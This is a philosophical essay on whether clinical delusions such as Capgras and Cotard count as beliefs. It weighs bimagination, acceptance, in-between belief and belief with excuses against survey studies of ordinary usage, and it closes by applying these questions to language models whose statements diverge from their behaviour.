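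Noordhof's second description works well for beauty, where it is easy to separate an opinion from an emotional response, but badly for the Juliet who misjudges her students. When she undervalues an essay or asks for extra proof that an applicant is capable, she is judging how intelligent someone is, so we can't dismiss her reaction as mere feeling. The secret belief doesn't fit her either, since she reaches the egalitarian conclusion even in private, with nobody to impress. His method of pairing a belief with an excuse therefore seems to fail for this Juliet.

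He is more convincing when he says that someone's dispositions are not simple to establish. We see what people do and have to work out what they would have done in other circumstances. Patients may, as Noordhof suggests, be too anxious to think the delusion through. If anxiety stops the Capgras patient from searching for his wife, he should start to search, or at least ask questions, when the anxiety lifts. If he stays as incurious as before, anxiety does not explain his inaction, and he lacks that part of a believer's profile.

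## Do ordinary speakers still say "believes" when a patient's words and actions conflict?

Schwitzgebel has written that with delusions, the assumptions behind our practice of ascribing beliefs "start to break down", and several other philosophers have assumed that delusions fit the ordinary idea of belief poorly. This is partly a claim about how people talk, so a survey can test it. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions*, Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2014) gave 635 American adults stories about delusions in five experiments and found that most were quite willing to say "believes".

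### Don and the woman he calls an impostor

In the main story, Don has been married to Katherine for ten years when a car accident injures his brain. He recovers his speech, his intelligence and nearly all his social skills, but he tells friends, family and doctors that an impostor has replaced Katherine. In one version he still shares meals, a home and a bed with her, while in the other he refuses to. In the first experiment, 121 people judged either whether Don believes that Katherine is an impostor or whether he thinks so "at least on some level". Between 90 and 100 per cent of each group said yes, and Don's treatment of Katherine made no significant difference. But with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment would have missed a modest effect.

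In the second experiment, 202 readers could express hesitation by answering on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−3) to "strongly agree" (3). In every version, Don lived with Katherine as before, but he called her an impostor either every day or once, a year after the accident. Average agreement was as follows.

| Statement | Don says it once | Don says it daily |
|---|---|---|
| Don believes she is an impostor | −0.76 | 1.54 |
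| Don thinks she is an impostor | 0.19 | 1.50 |
| Don believes she is his wife | 0.88 | −0.35 |
| Don thinks she is his wife | 1.40 | 0.68 |

When Don accused his wife of being an impostor only once, his conduct counted for more than his words, and readers tended to deny that he believed it. When he made the accusation daily, readers tended to say that he did believe it. Readers of the daily version also tended to agree that he thinks she is an impostor and that he thinks she is his wife. A third experiment gave both statements to the same people and found the same pattern, although the averages do not show how many individuals agreed with both. Schwitzgebel finds it confusing to ascribe contradictory beliefs to one person, but some ordinary speakers may not mind doing so, at least when the word is "thinks".

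The scale measures how much readers agree that Don holds the belief, not how fully they think he holds it. An average of 1.54 could come from readers who are fairly sure that he fully believes it, or from readers who are quite sure that he more or less does. This experiment also had no version in which Don avoids Katherine, so we can't compare his score with that of a patient who acts on what he says.

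The fourth experiment tested Currie's alternative, that the patient is imagining. The 137 participants read the daily version and answered in two groups. In one group, 90 per cent said that Don "at least on some level thinks" Katherine is an impostor, rather than that he "is just imagining" it. The other group had to choose between "actually believes" and "just imagines", and only 63 per cent chose belief. Rose, Buckwalter and Turri count both majorities in their favour, but more than a third of the second group chose imagination over unqualified belief, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that people see these delusions as stereotypical beliefs.

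They also draw on reaction times, since people are slower to classify unusual members of a category. In the fifth experiment, Don tells his boss that the boss is a foreign spy. Readers took about 11 seconds to judge whether Don believed this, both when he had a psychiatric disorder and when he just had a passion for mystery novels. But a mystery lover who calls his boss a spy every day is not a typical believer either, and readers' agreement that he believed it averaged 4.27 out of 7, barely above the midpoint. The equal times show at most that people find two odd cases equally easy to judge.

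### The same story in 22 countries

In *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017) presented Don's story in 17 languages to 5,788 people, in 26 samples from 22 countries. The samples included students, members of the public, Bedouin in Israel and Nasa people in Colombia. Each participant read one version and chose between "Don believes that Katherine is an imposter" and "Don does not believe that Katherine is an imposter". Excluding 234 people who misunderstood the story, 91 per cent ascribed the belief when Don avoided Katherine, and 80 per cent did when he lived with her as before.

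Don's conduct therefore had a real but small effect. Cramér's V, which measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1, was 0.152, and the researchers count values from 0.1 to 0.3 as small. His conduct seems to have deterred about one in eight of the people who would otherwise have said that he believed it.

The size of the drop varied widely. The published test statistics imply that belief ascription fell from 99 to 93 per cent in the United States, from 94 to 67 per cent in Mongolia, and from 95 to 61 per cent in Guangzhou, China. When Don lived with Katherine as before, belief ascription was significantly above 50 per cent everywhere except Guangzhou and Iran. In Iran it was about half, but only 70 per cent of readers there ascribed the belief even when Don avoided her, so the conflict between his words and actions cannot explain all of their reluctance.

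To explain the results, Rose, Machery and colleagues propose that people consult evidence of belief in a fixed order. On this account, if someone sincerely asserts something, we ascribe the belief to them and disregard the rest of their behaviour. We consider their conduct only if they assert nothing or we doubt their sincerity. The researchers suggest that this principle may be universal.

Taken strictly, the principle implies that Don's conduct should make no difference, because he says the same thing in both versions. But it made a difference of 11 percentage points overall and 34 in Guangzhou. The researchers allow that a minority may not follow the principle. Alternatively, nearly everyone may weigh words against conduct and, in this story, give more weight to the words. The results can't distinguish these explanations, since they come from one set of words and one pattern of conduct.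 If Don also asked Katherine to remind him what they had said at their wedding, people who weigh the evidence might change their minds, but people who follow the principle would not.

The earlier finding that a single accusation did not persuade readers fits weighing better than the rule, although a defender of the rule can say that a remark Don never repeats is not clearly sincere. In the 2017 study, Rose, Machery and colleagues did not ask participants whether Don was sincere, though all 25 English speakers they informally polled thought he probably was. If some of the 20 per cent of participants who denied that Don had the belief thought he didn't mean what he said, they were following the rule.

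Don's story also leaves out much of what makes the Capgras patient puzzling, such as whether Don worries about his real wife, looks for her, or wonders how the double knows so much. Readers may also have assumed that his brain injury broke the usual connection between believing something and acting on it, which is close to what Bayne and Pacherie think. The wording of the 2017 story does help the researchers, though. It introduces Don's shared meals with the word "Surprisingly", which implies that a believer would act differently, yet most readers still ascribed the belief. They therefore seem to regard fitting conduct as typical of belief but not essential to it.

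The study's biggest limitation is that participants could choose between only two answers. Tumulty, in *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, defends the view that some belief attributions are neither determinately true nor determinately false. Participants who shared this view, or who thought that Don sort of believes it, had no way to say so. The 80 per cent figure reflects a choice between two answers, and many participants might have preferred a third.

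### Thick and thin belief

Other experiments have let people ascribe belief in more than one way. In *Belief through Thick and Thin*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015) argue that the everyday concept of belief has two senses. A thin belief is just a representation of something as true, stored as information. A thick belief is a thin belief plus something more, such as emotional endorsement, open avowal or active promotion of a cause.

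In one experiment, participants read about Karen, whose parents taught her at home that the earth is at the centre of the universe. She learns in a university physics class that the earth revolves around the sun and gives that answer in the exam, but privately sticks to what her parents taught her. Only 11 per cent of readers said Karen believes that the earth revolves around the sun, while 66 per cent of another group said that "at least on some level" she thinks so. The gap remained when the same people answered both questions, with 20 per cent accepting "believes" and 52 per cent accepting "thinks". When Karen also told her friends that she couldn't deny the evidence, 61 per cent said she believes that the earth revolves around the sun.

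The phrase "at least on some level" may, however, just make people more willing to agree. When Buckwalter and colleagues asked whether Karen *knows* that the earth revolves around the sun, 47 per cent said yes. In a follow-up that asked whether she knows it at least on some level, 80 per cent said yes, and nobody has proposed a thin kind of knowledge to explain this. The phrase does not make people agree to everything, since only 28 per cent said that a student who had picked an exam answer at random thought, on some level, that it was right. Still, people who will not say that Karen believes something will often say that she thinks it on some level. This is some evidence that people want to give qualified answers, a preference the 2017 study could not detect.

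In these terms, the Don who repeats his accusation every day has a thick belief that Katherine is an impostor and at most a thin belief that she is his wife. Buckwalter and colleagues suggest that thin beliefs are either present or absent, while the features that thicken them come in degrees, and that this might explain in-between belief. The Capgras patient would then definitely have a thin belief in the impostor, and only its thickness would be in doubt. Frankish, by contrast, holds that level 1 belief, the more basic of his two kinds, comes in degrees. We can't learn much about a particular patient from the distinction between thick and thin belief, because avowal alone can make a belief thick. A man who only talks about the impostor and a man who also calls the police could both have thick beliefs.

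The same research bears on Schwitzgebel's verdict that Ben knows the bridge is closed without determinately believing it. Blake Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel described a student, Kate, who has studied the date of Queen Elizabeth's death but panics in the exam, decides she will have to guess, and writes the correct year. In one group, 87 per cent said that Kate knows the date, but only 37 per cent of a separate group said that she believes it. The result depends on the wording, since roughly 60 per cent ascribed both knowledge and belief when David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer explained that believing could mean still holding the information in mind, even if Kate couldn't access it. Still, the original result makes Schwitzgebel's verdict on Ben look less eccentric.

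### Believing out of loyalty

Ordinary speakers notice a difference much like the one Frankish draws between beliefs and non-doxastic acceptances, but they use "believes" for both. *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind* (Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, 2025) describes Adam, who hears a rumour that his old friend John stole money from a charity. In one version, Adam doubts the rumour because it doesn't fit what he knows about John, and strong evidence would change his mind. In the other, he wants to be loyal, and accepting John's guilt would feel like wronging him.

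In the first of three studies, 383 American adults each read one story of this kind. Those who read about attitudes based on loyalty, faith or similar values were more likely to choose "believes" over "thinks" and to say that the character had decided to believe the claim, and less likely to find it natural to express the attitude as a probability. They did not judge the character to be significantly more certain than other participants did, so confidence alone did not explain the difference.

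A loyal Adam treats John as innocent for a practical reason, much as Frankish's non-doxastic accepter would, yet people are, if anything, more willing to call his attitude a belief. *Choosing and refusing* (Turri, Rose and Buckwalter, 2017) reports seven experiments suggesting that the ordinary concept also allows people to believe something voluntarily. If so, Cohen's contrast between involuntary belief and voluntary acceptance does not match everyday speech. Frankish could answer that people mistake the loyal attitude for a belief. Vesga and colleagues reply to this possibility that once we agree there are two attitudes with different functions, it matters little whether we call both of them beliefs.

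None of these stories concerned a delusion. In a later study in the series, participants compared two people who agreed on something, such as that there is alien life on earth, but one said "I believe" and the other "I think". On average, participants expected the first to be more likely to act on it, whether by becoming a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts or by anonymously giving $1,000 to research on threats from aliens. Vesga and colleagues attribute this to the greater certainty that "I believe" conveys. People may therefore be willing to say that Don believes his wife is an impostor even though, in other settings, the word "believe" leads them to expect action.

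### What usage can settle

In *Two roles for belief attribution* (2017), Schwitzgebel says that we attribute beliefs both to report what a person would say and to predict or explain what the person will do. The surveys tell readers both what Don says and how he behaves, so they have nothing to predict and may have answered by reporting his opinion. Someone deciding whether Katherine is safe at home might answer differently. In a comment on the same post, Schwitzgebel adds that people ordinarily, and mistakenly, picture a single deep-down state behind both speech and conduct. He can therefore accept the survey results and keep his account of belief, but he would have to give up his claim that the practice of ascribing beliefs starts to break down.

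The surveys do weaken his argument from Daiyu, who has the strange "belief" that most pearls are white but says that most are black. Someone who looked only at her assertions would also deny that she believes most pearls are white, so our agreement that she doesn't believe it fails to show that the ordinary concept requires more than the right words.

The argument from functional role has a similar problem. Its first premise is that a belief must play a belief's role. If this is meant to describe the everyday concept, and the role has to include fitting conduct, the surveys are strong evidence against it. Speakers may be right to attribute belief even when conduct doesn't fit, since *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences* (2025) finds that the correlation between beliefs and behaviour is generally below 0.2, so differences in belief would typically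 account for less than 4 per cent of the variation in behaviour. But this finding is about beliefs in general, and the belief that one's wife is missing ought to affect behaviour much more than most.

A philosopher can also defend the premise as a proposal for improving the concept. Wilkinson, for example, takes his definition of belief from Marcus, who proposed it as a revision of the concept. Asking people about Don also can't test Egan's hypothesis about the representations in a patient's head. Rose, Buckwalter and Turri say they don't mean to discredit either kind of project, though they regard departing from ordinary usage as a drawback. Porcher (2018), in *The Doxastic Status of Delusion and the Limits of Folk Psychology*, cites their findings but still thinks that whether delusions are beliefs is a largely terminological question, and that asking it does little to help a scientific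 theory of delusion.

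## Are these categories principled or ad hoc?

Porcher also objects specifically to Egan's bimagination, which seems to him "so ad hoc" that we might as well call delusion an attitude in its own right, with whatever features delusions turn out to have. We could then call Capgras and Cotard each an attitude too, but it is hard to see what we would learn by doing so.

A hypothesis is ad hoc if someone introduced it to deal with an awkward case and it has no other use. Egan introduced bimagination to deal with awkward cases, but that alone is not a fault, since many good ideas start that way. Whether bimagination is ad hoc depends on whether it is useful for anything else.

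### Four tests for a new attitude

Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, thinks we should add a new belief-like state to our picture of the mind only if it differs clearly from the ones we already have and helps to explain cases its inventor didn't have in mind. His target is alief, Gendler's term for automatic, habitual responses. Aliefs are supposed to develop before beliefs do, so they ought to be useful for describing very young children. But infants seem to expect a person to look for an object where that person wrongly thinks it is. Gendler says that aliefs take no account of the possibility that appearances mislead, so the infants can't be thinking of other people as having only aliefs. Someone who didn't want to credit infants with an idea of belief would need another new state, which Thompson calls "celief" to show how easily such categories multiply.

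His requirements, together with Noordhof's criticisms of Egan, suggest four tests for any new category of attitude.

1. Does it apply outside the case that prompted it?
2. Is its functional role clear enough to tell us how a person in that state would behave in other cases?
3. Does it predict anything that we didn't already know?
4. Does it explain the original case better than an ordinary belief with excusing conditions does?

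### How bimagination fares

Egan extends his reasoning to self-deception, but the state he proposes there lies between belief and desire, so it is another new attitude rather than another use for bimagination. Bimagination would also apply to the children Schellenberg describes as absorbed in pretence if they came close to believing what they pretend, but the evidence that they do is weak.

The role of bimagination is also unclear. Noordhof calls the state "tailor-made" for delusions and asks when it would interact with a person's beliefs and how it would affect her emotions. He cites the philosopher Robert Matthews's objection that bimagination plays no role that is useful to scientific psychology more widely. Belief does play such a role. If all you know about a woman is that she believes a bridge is unsafe, you can still expect her to avoid it, warn her children about it and be surprised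 to see a lorry cross it. If she bimagines this instead, you can expect some of these things, but you can't tell which.

Egan could answer Matthews by being more specific, for example by saying that bimaginings produce assertions and fear as beliefs do, but lead to further conclusions only in the way imaginings do. That claim could be tested. But it would exclude patients such as Fred, who looked for his wife and wanted to report her missing, so Egan would need a different version for them. With enough versions, the account would amount to Porcher's suggestion that each delusion is an attitude of its own.

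Egan himself has objected to a new category on similar grounds. In a 2011 passage that Thompson quotes, Egan doubted that Gendler's cases justified "wheeling in the big gun of a new fundamental taxonomical category". He might say that bimagination is a more modest addition, because it consists of causal links that beliefs and imaginings already have. That is fair, but it leaves open what we should expect of someone who bimagines something.

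### Acceptance and in-between belief

The charge of being ad hoc is much weaker against acceptance. Bratman and Cohen wrote about acceptance in planning and professional life long before Frankish applied the idea to delusions. Lawyers would still accept their clients' innocence even if nobody had ever had a delusion. Thompson, who is hostile to new categories, includes acceptance among the states we already recognise. Acceptance also has a fairly clear role in conscious reasoning.

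But even a category that wasn't invented to explain delusions can be applied to them in an ad hoc way. Frankish's non-doxastic proposal requires a practical motive, which is hard to find in the Capgras and Cotard delusions. If the only evidence for the motive is the delusion itself, Frankish has made up the motive to fit the case.

In-between belief has many uses outside delusion. Porcher repeats several of Schwitzgebel's examples. In one, you once knew a colleague's surname and will have completely forgotten it by the time you are eighty, but there is probably no moment when you suddenly stop believing it is his name. In another, a schoolteacher defines a prime number as any positive whole number evenly divisible only by 1 and itself. This definition wrongly includes 1, yet she never lists 1 as a prime and denies that it is one if asked. It would be misleading simply to say that she believes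 her definition. The philosopher H. H. Price had already described a man who is a sincere theist on Sundays but shows no sign of it on weekdays, and had called this "half-belief".

The second test hardly applies to in-between belief, which is only a label for a partial match and has no functional role of its own. For the same reason, the label doesn't add a new kind of mental state. Schwitzgebel can fairly be criticized, though, for leaving the reasons for the mismatch to further research.

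### Noordhof's dilemma

Noordhof thinks philosophers who deny that delusions are beliefs face a dilemma. If they attribute some other familiar state to the patient, he remains about as puzzling as before. Currie still has to explain why the husband doesn't worry about his wife, and Frankish has to explain why anyone would accept something so dreadful. If they propose a hybrid state instead, it can fit the patient perfectly, but only because they designed it to, so it tells us little. Noordhof says the difficulty is "to strike a balance between fitting and informing".

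A new kind of state could escape the dilemma and be informative if its inventor spelled out its role without relying on the patients it was meant to explain. Dub comes closest with his temporary simulated belief, which healthy people would also have, but it fits lasting delusions poorly.

Noordhof also sets two requirements for a better alternative to belief. The patient's failures to act and to draw conclusions should follow from the normal working of the state he is in, and more naturally than they would from excuses. A person in that state should also strike us as having a delusion, whereas someone who merely imagines that an impostor has replaced his wife does not.

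### Are excuses any less ad hoc?

Noordhof prefers to say that the patient has an ordinary belief and is in excusing conditions, because we already know roughly what beliefs do and how fear or distraction can interfere with them. Some excuses also apply outside delusion. In Noordhof's example from *Delusion and Doxasticism*, a man believes that a gun is unloaded, and someone offers him £5 to point it at his own head and pull the trigger. He may hesitate, but nobody would conclude that he only imagines the gun is unloaded. High stakes make everyone more cautious about acting on their beliefs, so we haven't invented this excuse to protect a theory.

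Egan's best reply is that excuses for the missing effects of belief can be invented as freely as categories. Suppose we say that the Capgras patient doesn't search for his wife because he is anxious, doesn't question the double because he is distracted, isn't upset because his emotions are flattened, and stays at home because he has nowhere else to go. Each of these may be true. But if we add another excuse whenever an effect is missing, we are fitting the belief to the patient just as closely as Egan fits bimagination to him.

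Noordhof's criticism of Schwitzgebel makes this worry more pressing. Schwitzgebel claims that a state is a belief only if it actually plays the role of one in the person who has it. Noordhof replies that a patient's belief need never play this role if the patient is always in excusing conditions. If so, it is hard to see what such a patient could do, or fail to do, that would show he lacks the belief.

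Noordhof is stricter about masking in his reply to the philosopher Carolina Flores. She argues that patients keep the capacity to respond rationally to evidence against their delusions, and that strange experiences, motives and biases only mask it. He compares this with a runner whose injury makes her stop before two miles. She still has the capacity to run, but not, at present, to run two miles. He concludes that if a persistent feature of a person prevents her from doing something reliably even in favourable circumstances, that counts against her having the capacity to do it. But then a persistent condition that stops a husband from ever looking for his wife should count against his being disposed to look for her. Noordhof could say that a capacity requires reliability, whereas a belief only has to have its effects in standard circumstances, but he would then have to say which circumstances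 are standard for a man whose illness never goes away.

Bayne and Pacherie deny that emotion is part of what belief is, so they don't have to excuse patients for lacking the right emotions. Porcher reports Tumulty's reply that shortening the list of dispositions required for belief makes each remaining one matter more. Lacking one of three dispositions is a larger shortfall than lacking one of five, and patients don't do noticeably better with the dispositions that remain.

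We can test an excuse in much the same way as a category. Depression does well, since it affects people who have no delusions, its effects on motivation are familiar, and we can predict that a patient will become more active if it lifts. Noordhof also suggests that patients try to keep a delusion apart from their other beliefs because it would otherwise disrupt their lives. This is less satisfactory, because unless we can find out how disruptive the delusion would be without looking at how isolated the patient keeps it, we have only redescribed what we wanted to explain.

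### What each account would lead us to expect

Suppose we change the circumstances of the husband who calls his wife an impostor but lives contentedly with her. The predictions below are inferred from the accounts, whose defenders might dispute some of them.

| Change | Belief with excuses | Bimagination | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on the claim costs him more | He acts less, but will bear a high cost to get his wife back | Unclear until Egan says how bimaginings affect action | He soon gives up, because only the wish to follow his policy moves him |
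| The setting changes | He takes the claim to be true everywhere, unless the new setting brings an excuse | The claim affects him in fewer settings than a belief would, but it is unclear which | The claim affects what he says and plans, and has less effect on his habits |
| Someone points out a contradiction | He explains it away or becomes less sure | He may leave both claims standing | He defends the claim, and gives it up only if his reason for accepting it goes |
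| Someone measures his emotional response to the thought that his wife is in danger | Alarm, unless his emotions are flattened in general | Some alarm, because both beliefs and imaginings cause emotion | Little alarm, if at level 1 he still believes she is at home |

In-between belief has no column because a patient who only partly matches a believer's profile could show any of these results. Schwitzgebel would expect only that patients who resemble believers in one respect will tend to resemble them in others.

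#### Cost

The case reports that Noordhof and Clipp discuss do not vary in a controlled way how much patients must sacrifice to act on their delusions, so they do not test the predictions about sacrifice. Some patients do make large sacrifices. Noordhof mentions a mother who became convinced that her daughter was an impostor and refused food in case it was poisoned. A belief explains this more easily than a policy that she had only a weak desire to follow. Porcher cites a study by Simon Wessely and colleagues in which 77 per cent of 59 patients with delusions had acted on them in the month before they entered hospital. But many of them may have been admitted because they acted on a delusion, and the figure does not show what they would have done if acting had been harder.

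A researcher could ask a patient to spend ten minutes helping to find his wife, and then to spend a whole day. If he agreed to the ten minutes but refused the day, that would favour acceptance over belief, provided he would readily give a day to other things he cared about. Doctors might reasonably object to staging a search for a woman who isn't missing.

#### Setting

Imaginings usually stop guiding action when the game is over, and even during the game people keep track of what is real. Noordhof cites an experiment by Golomb and Kuersten in which an adult and some children pretended that a piece of playdough was food. The children were surprised when the adult actually bit into it. The Capgras patient makes his claim both at home and in the clinic, and there is no game that ends, so his attitude is more like belief in this respect.

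Observations of individual patients give some evidence about changes of setting. The doxastic view can fairly easily accommodate the man who took his parents for impostors only when he saw them because, as Noordhof points out, the strange experience in Capgras is visual, so a familiar voice provides competing evidence. Fred's case is more difficult. Clipp (2020) recounts in *Delusions as Hetero-Dynamic Property Clusters* that Fred once came back from searching the streets for his wife, looked relieved to find her at home and anxiously asked where she had been. At other times, too, he neither called her an impostor nor treated her as one. He was looking at the same face throughout, so a change from sight to sound can't explain this. One wouldn't expect it of a standing policy either, unless his reason for the policy also came and went.

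#### Contradiction

The interviews by Buchanan and colleagues, in which most patients ignored an apparent contradiction, come closest to testing any of these predictions. The result fits bimagination, but someone who believes the delusion could also ignore a contradiction out of weariness.

Other patients do answer, as in a report by Andrew Young and Kate Leafhead that Porcher quotes. They asked a woman known as JK, who said that she was dead, whether she could feel her heart beat. She said that she could, but that since she had such feelings even though she was dead, they were clearly not evidence that she was alive. Her conclusion follows from the premise that she was dead. One would expect a believer to explain the evidence away like this, but someone who had adopted the premise as a policy would say the same.

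The case of DS, who took his father for an impostor, is also less decisive than it looks. His father came into the room and announced that the impostor had gone to China and that he, the real father, was back. According to Clipp, DS accepted this but returned to the delusion a week later. His acceptance shows that he could reason from the delusion, because if the impostor had left, the man in the room might well be his father. But the announcement added to the story without contradicting the delusion, and a child playing a game will also accept such an addition.

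#### Emotion

Researchers have measured emotional responses in Capgras patients, but mainly to faces. Egan, Frankish and the defenders of the doxastic view can all agree that a patient's weak response to his wife's face helps to cause the delusion. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to measure how he responds to the thought that his real wife is in danger.

A calm response from the husband would be awkward for Egan's view as well as for the doxastic view. Noordhof distinguishes imagining from supposing partly by their emotional effects. People who imagine that a friend has had a serious accident are usually moved by it, but people who only suppose it for the sake of argument needn't be. If the husband's state is a mixture of belief and imagination, both should make him uneasy. His calm would be more like that of someone supposing something, which fits Frankish's and Dub's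 views better.

Defenders of the doxastic view can attribute the husband's lack of concern about his missing wife to flattened emotions. In that case he should also be unusually calm about other bad news. If he weeps at the death of a neighbour, general flattening does not explain his lack of concern about his wife.

Some patients' emotions fit their delusions very well. Porcher quotes the writer Esmé Weijun Wang on the start of her Cotard delusion. She woke her husband before sunrise, crying with joy, to tell him that they were both dead and that she had a second chance. She concluded that she was in an afterlife and became kinder, even to telemarketers. She reasoned, acted and felt as someone who believed this would, and nothing in her account requires an in-between attitude.

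None of this evidence rules out bimagination, partly because Egan's account commits him to so little. Belief with excuses can be just as hard to test if its defenders choose the excuse after seeing what the patient does. They can avoid this by naming the excuse first, as in the example of flattened emotion.

### Doing without a new category

One alternative is that the husband has contradictory beliefs. He believes both that the woman is an impostor and that she is his wife, and he is irrational for believing both. Thompson describes another version, which David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed and Egan has defended in other work. On this view, a single mind can contain several separate sets of beliefs. One set might guide what the husband tells his doctors, and another what he does at dinner.

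Dividing the mind into separate sets of beliefs requires no attitude except belief, and philosophers already use the idea to explain other things. Noordhof describes Donald Davidson's account of self-deception, in which a partition in the mind separates the unwelcome belief from the comforting one. The self-deceiver has a motive for keeping them apart. It is harder to see why a Capgras patient's mind would divide in this way, since the delusion is itself the distressing thought. We would also still face the original puzzle of why the set containing the impostor belief controls what the patient says but never leads him to look for his wife.

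#### Property clusters

Clipp suggests that delusions differ from other attitudes in how their features hold together. The philosopher of science Richard Boyd proposed that the members of many natural kinds share a cluster of properties that underlying mechanisms keep together, although no single property is essential. According to Clipp, beliefs fit this account because their typical features reinforce one another, so a belief tends to return to its usual state after being disturbed. The features of a delusion do not reinforce one another, so shifting influences can change them quickly and for no obvious reason.

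Unlike the other accounts, Clipp's model predicts that the mixture of features will be unstable within a single patient. Fred and DS are both unstable in this way, but Clipp uses these two patients to motivate the model, so they can't also show that it holds for patients in general. Many delusions also stay much the same for years. The model has no obvious use outside delusion. Clipp accepts that its predictions will be less detailed than those we can make about stable kinds, and compares them to a weather forecast, which is "nothing to sneeze at". Clipp intends the model only as a description and leaves the question of what moves the magnets to future research.

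#### Beliefs in images, and overactive imagination

Two other proposals relate imagination to belief without requiring a state halfway between them. In *Imaginative Beliefs*, Myers argues that some imaginings are beliefs. For example, Madelyn pictures her leftover soup filling a large container, sees that it will fit, and reaches for that container. Myers counts her mental image as a belief because it depends on her evidence about the soup, she draws conclusions from it, and it guides what she does. A thought can be both an imagining and a belief because "imagining" in this sense refers to the thought's format, which is a picture instead of something like a sentence, while "believing" refers to the person's attitude to it.

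This gives Egan no support, because Madelyn's thought plays the whole role of a belief. Myers denies that imagining in the other sense, an attitude that takes no stand on whether something is true, could ever be believing. Even if a Capgras patient's delusion consisted of vivid images of a stranger with his wife's face, we would still have to ask whether he believed what they showed. Myers mentions delusions only as one of several borderline cases of belief.

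Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2025), in *Overactive (and Underactive) Imagination*, discuss people who act on things they say they don't believe. One person denies that ghosts exist but won't walk through a graveyard at night. Another claims to know the oven is off but has to go and check. Some philosophers would call these in-between beliefs. Bourne and Caddick Bourne think that in some of these cases the person is preoccupied with imagining how an event could be explained if the world worked differently, while knowing that it doesn't.

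The Capgras patient insists on a claim but fails to act on it, whereas the person at the graveyard acts on a claim while denying it. Overactive imagination therefore does little to explain delusions. It matters more as a rival explanation of some of the everyday cases that make in-between belief look useful outside psychiatry. It doesn't explain all of them, since imagination has nothing to do with slowly forgetting a colleague's surname.

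### Porcher's proposal to drop the question

Porcher recommends that researchers stop asking "Are delusions beliefs?" and instead study the processes that produce delusions. He relies partly on a test for verbal disputes that he takes from Dub. If two people cannot state their disagreement without a certain word, they disagree only about how to use that word. For example, people who argue over whether a cucumber is a fruit already agree about cucumbers and disagree only about how to use the word "fruit". Clipp reaches a similar conclusion about delusions, because the two sides mostly agree that patients resist evidence, act on the delusion less than one would expect and tolerate inconsistency.

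Part of the dispute remains after the test, however. We can ask, without using the word "belief", whether a patient would search for his wife if his anxiety lifted, or whether he would give up a day to find her. Frankish and the defenders of the doxastic view have reason to answer differently. The test does eliminate the question of whether a state with six of the ten typical effects of belief should be called a belief.

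Porcher also argues that attitudes are the wrong tools for a science of delusion. Delusions vary so much that no single attitude will describe them all, and saying that a patient believes or bimagines something doesn't connect his behaviour with anything in his brain. He quotes the philosopher Dominic Murphy's advice to find out first how the mind works, and then ask which of its breakdowns matter to us. Porcher wants explanations at every level, from molecular biology to the patient's experience and his society. For example, the judge Daniel Paul Schreber wrote that everything that happened referred to him. Porcher thinks the useful questions are what caused these experiences and why Schreber interpreted them as he did.

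This is good advice about where to look for causes, but researchers still need to describe what they are trying to explain. A theory of the mechanism has to cover both what the husband tells his doctors and how he treats his wife at dinner. Egan, Frankish and Schwitzgebel have at least shown that we can't assume that whatever explains what he says also explains what he does.

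## Which intermediate categories have been proposed for language models?

Language models also raise the question of how closely an assertion is connected with everything else its source does. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and companies then train it further to answer people as a chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It explained the scheme correctly, produced words that did not rhyme, and then seemed to recognise the mistake. Seven models were tested on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94 per cent of their definitions were correct. But when asked yes-or-no questions about concepts they had defined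 correctly, the models misjudged more than a quarter of the examples, compared with the half that guessing would have got wrong.

Some of these mismatches may be failures of skill, since a person can define a sonnet without being able to write one. Others are more like the gap between what people say about themselves and how they act. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models' self-descriptions gave an average altruism score of 77.5 per cent, while their behaviour scored 65.6 per cent. Both studies used models that are now old, and stronger models are generally more consistent.

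### Two reasons to avoid the ordinary word

One reason to want a special category is that language models may not be the kind of thing that can have beliefs. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. If the words "Paris is the capital of France" mean nothing when a chatbot produces them, they do not express a belief, however reliably it produces them. Other philosophers think that a believer must be conscious, or must interact with the world through a body.

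The other reason is that a state may play only part of belief's role, whatever kind of thing is in that state. Delusions raise only this doubt, since nobody denies that the Capgras patient has other beliefs, such as what he ate for dinner. With a chatbot, people can doubt both whether the system has beliefs at all and whether a given state is one. Settling one doubt does not settle the other, because an unconscious robot might act on a piece of information with perfect consistency and a conscious person might hardly act on a conviction.

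Computer scientists sometimes use "delusion" to mean something else. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it mainly for incorrect factual statements. These raise no special puzzle about attitudes, because an ordinary false belief could produce them.

### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel has proposed a new term that sets aside the doubt about the system. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, he defends superficialism about belief, the view that whether someone believes something depends only on facts near the surface and not on how their brain or circuits work. He takes these surface facts to be the dispositions that make up a believer's profile.

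Schwitzgebel imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who would do, feel and conclude the same things about plaid dungarees, which they both find hideous. Their internal structures are different, so someone might insist that Trina believes the dungarees are hideous while Jordan only "schmelieves" it. We would then need another word for what they have in common. Schwitzgebel thinks this word would be more useful than the other two, because we could use it to predict that neither friend would want the dungarees as a birthday present.

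Since conscious feelings are part of the profile, he holds that a system without consciousness could at best be an in-between believer. He expects researchers to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. Meanwhile people will need to discuss what these systems are likely to do, so he introduces belief*, which is belief without any commitment to consciousness. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it does the following:

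- It consistently says so when someone asks.
- It often says so when this is relevant to another question.
- It rarely denies it or professes ignorance.
- It draws obvious conclusions from it when they matter.
- It keeps these dispositions unless it receives evidence to the contrary.

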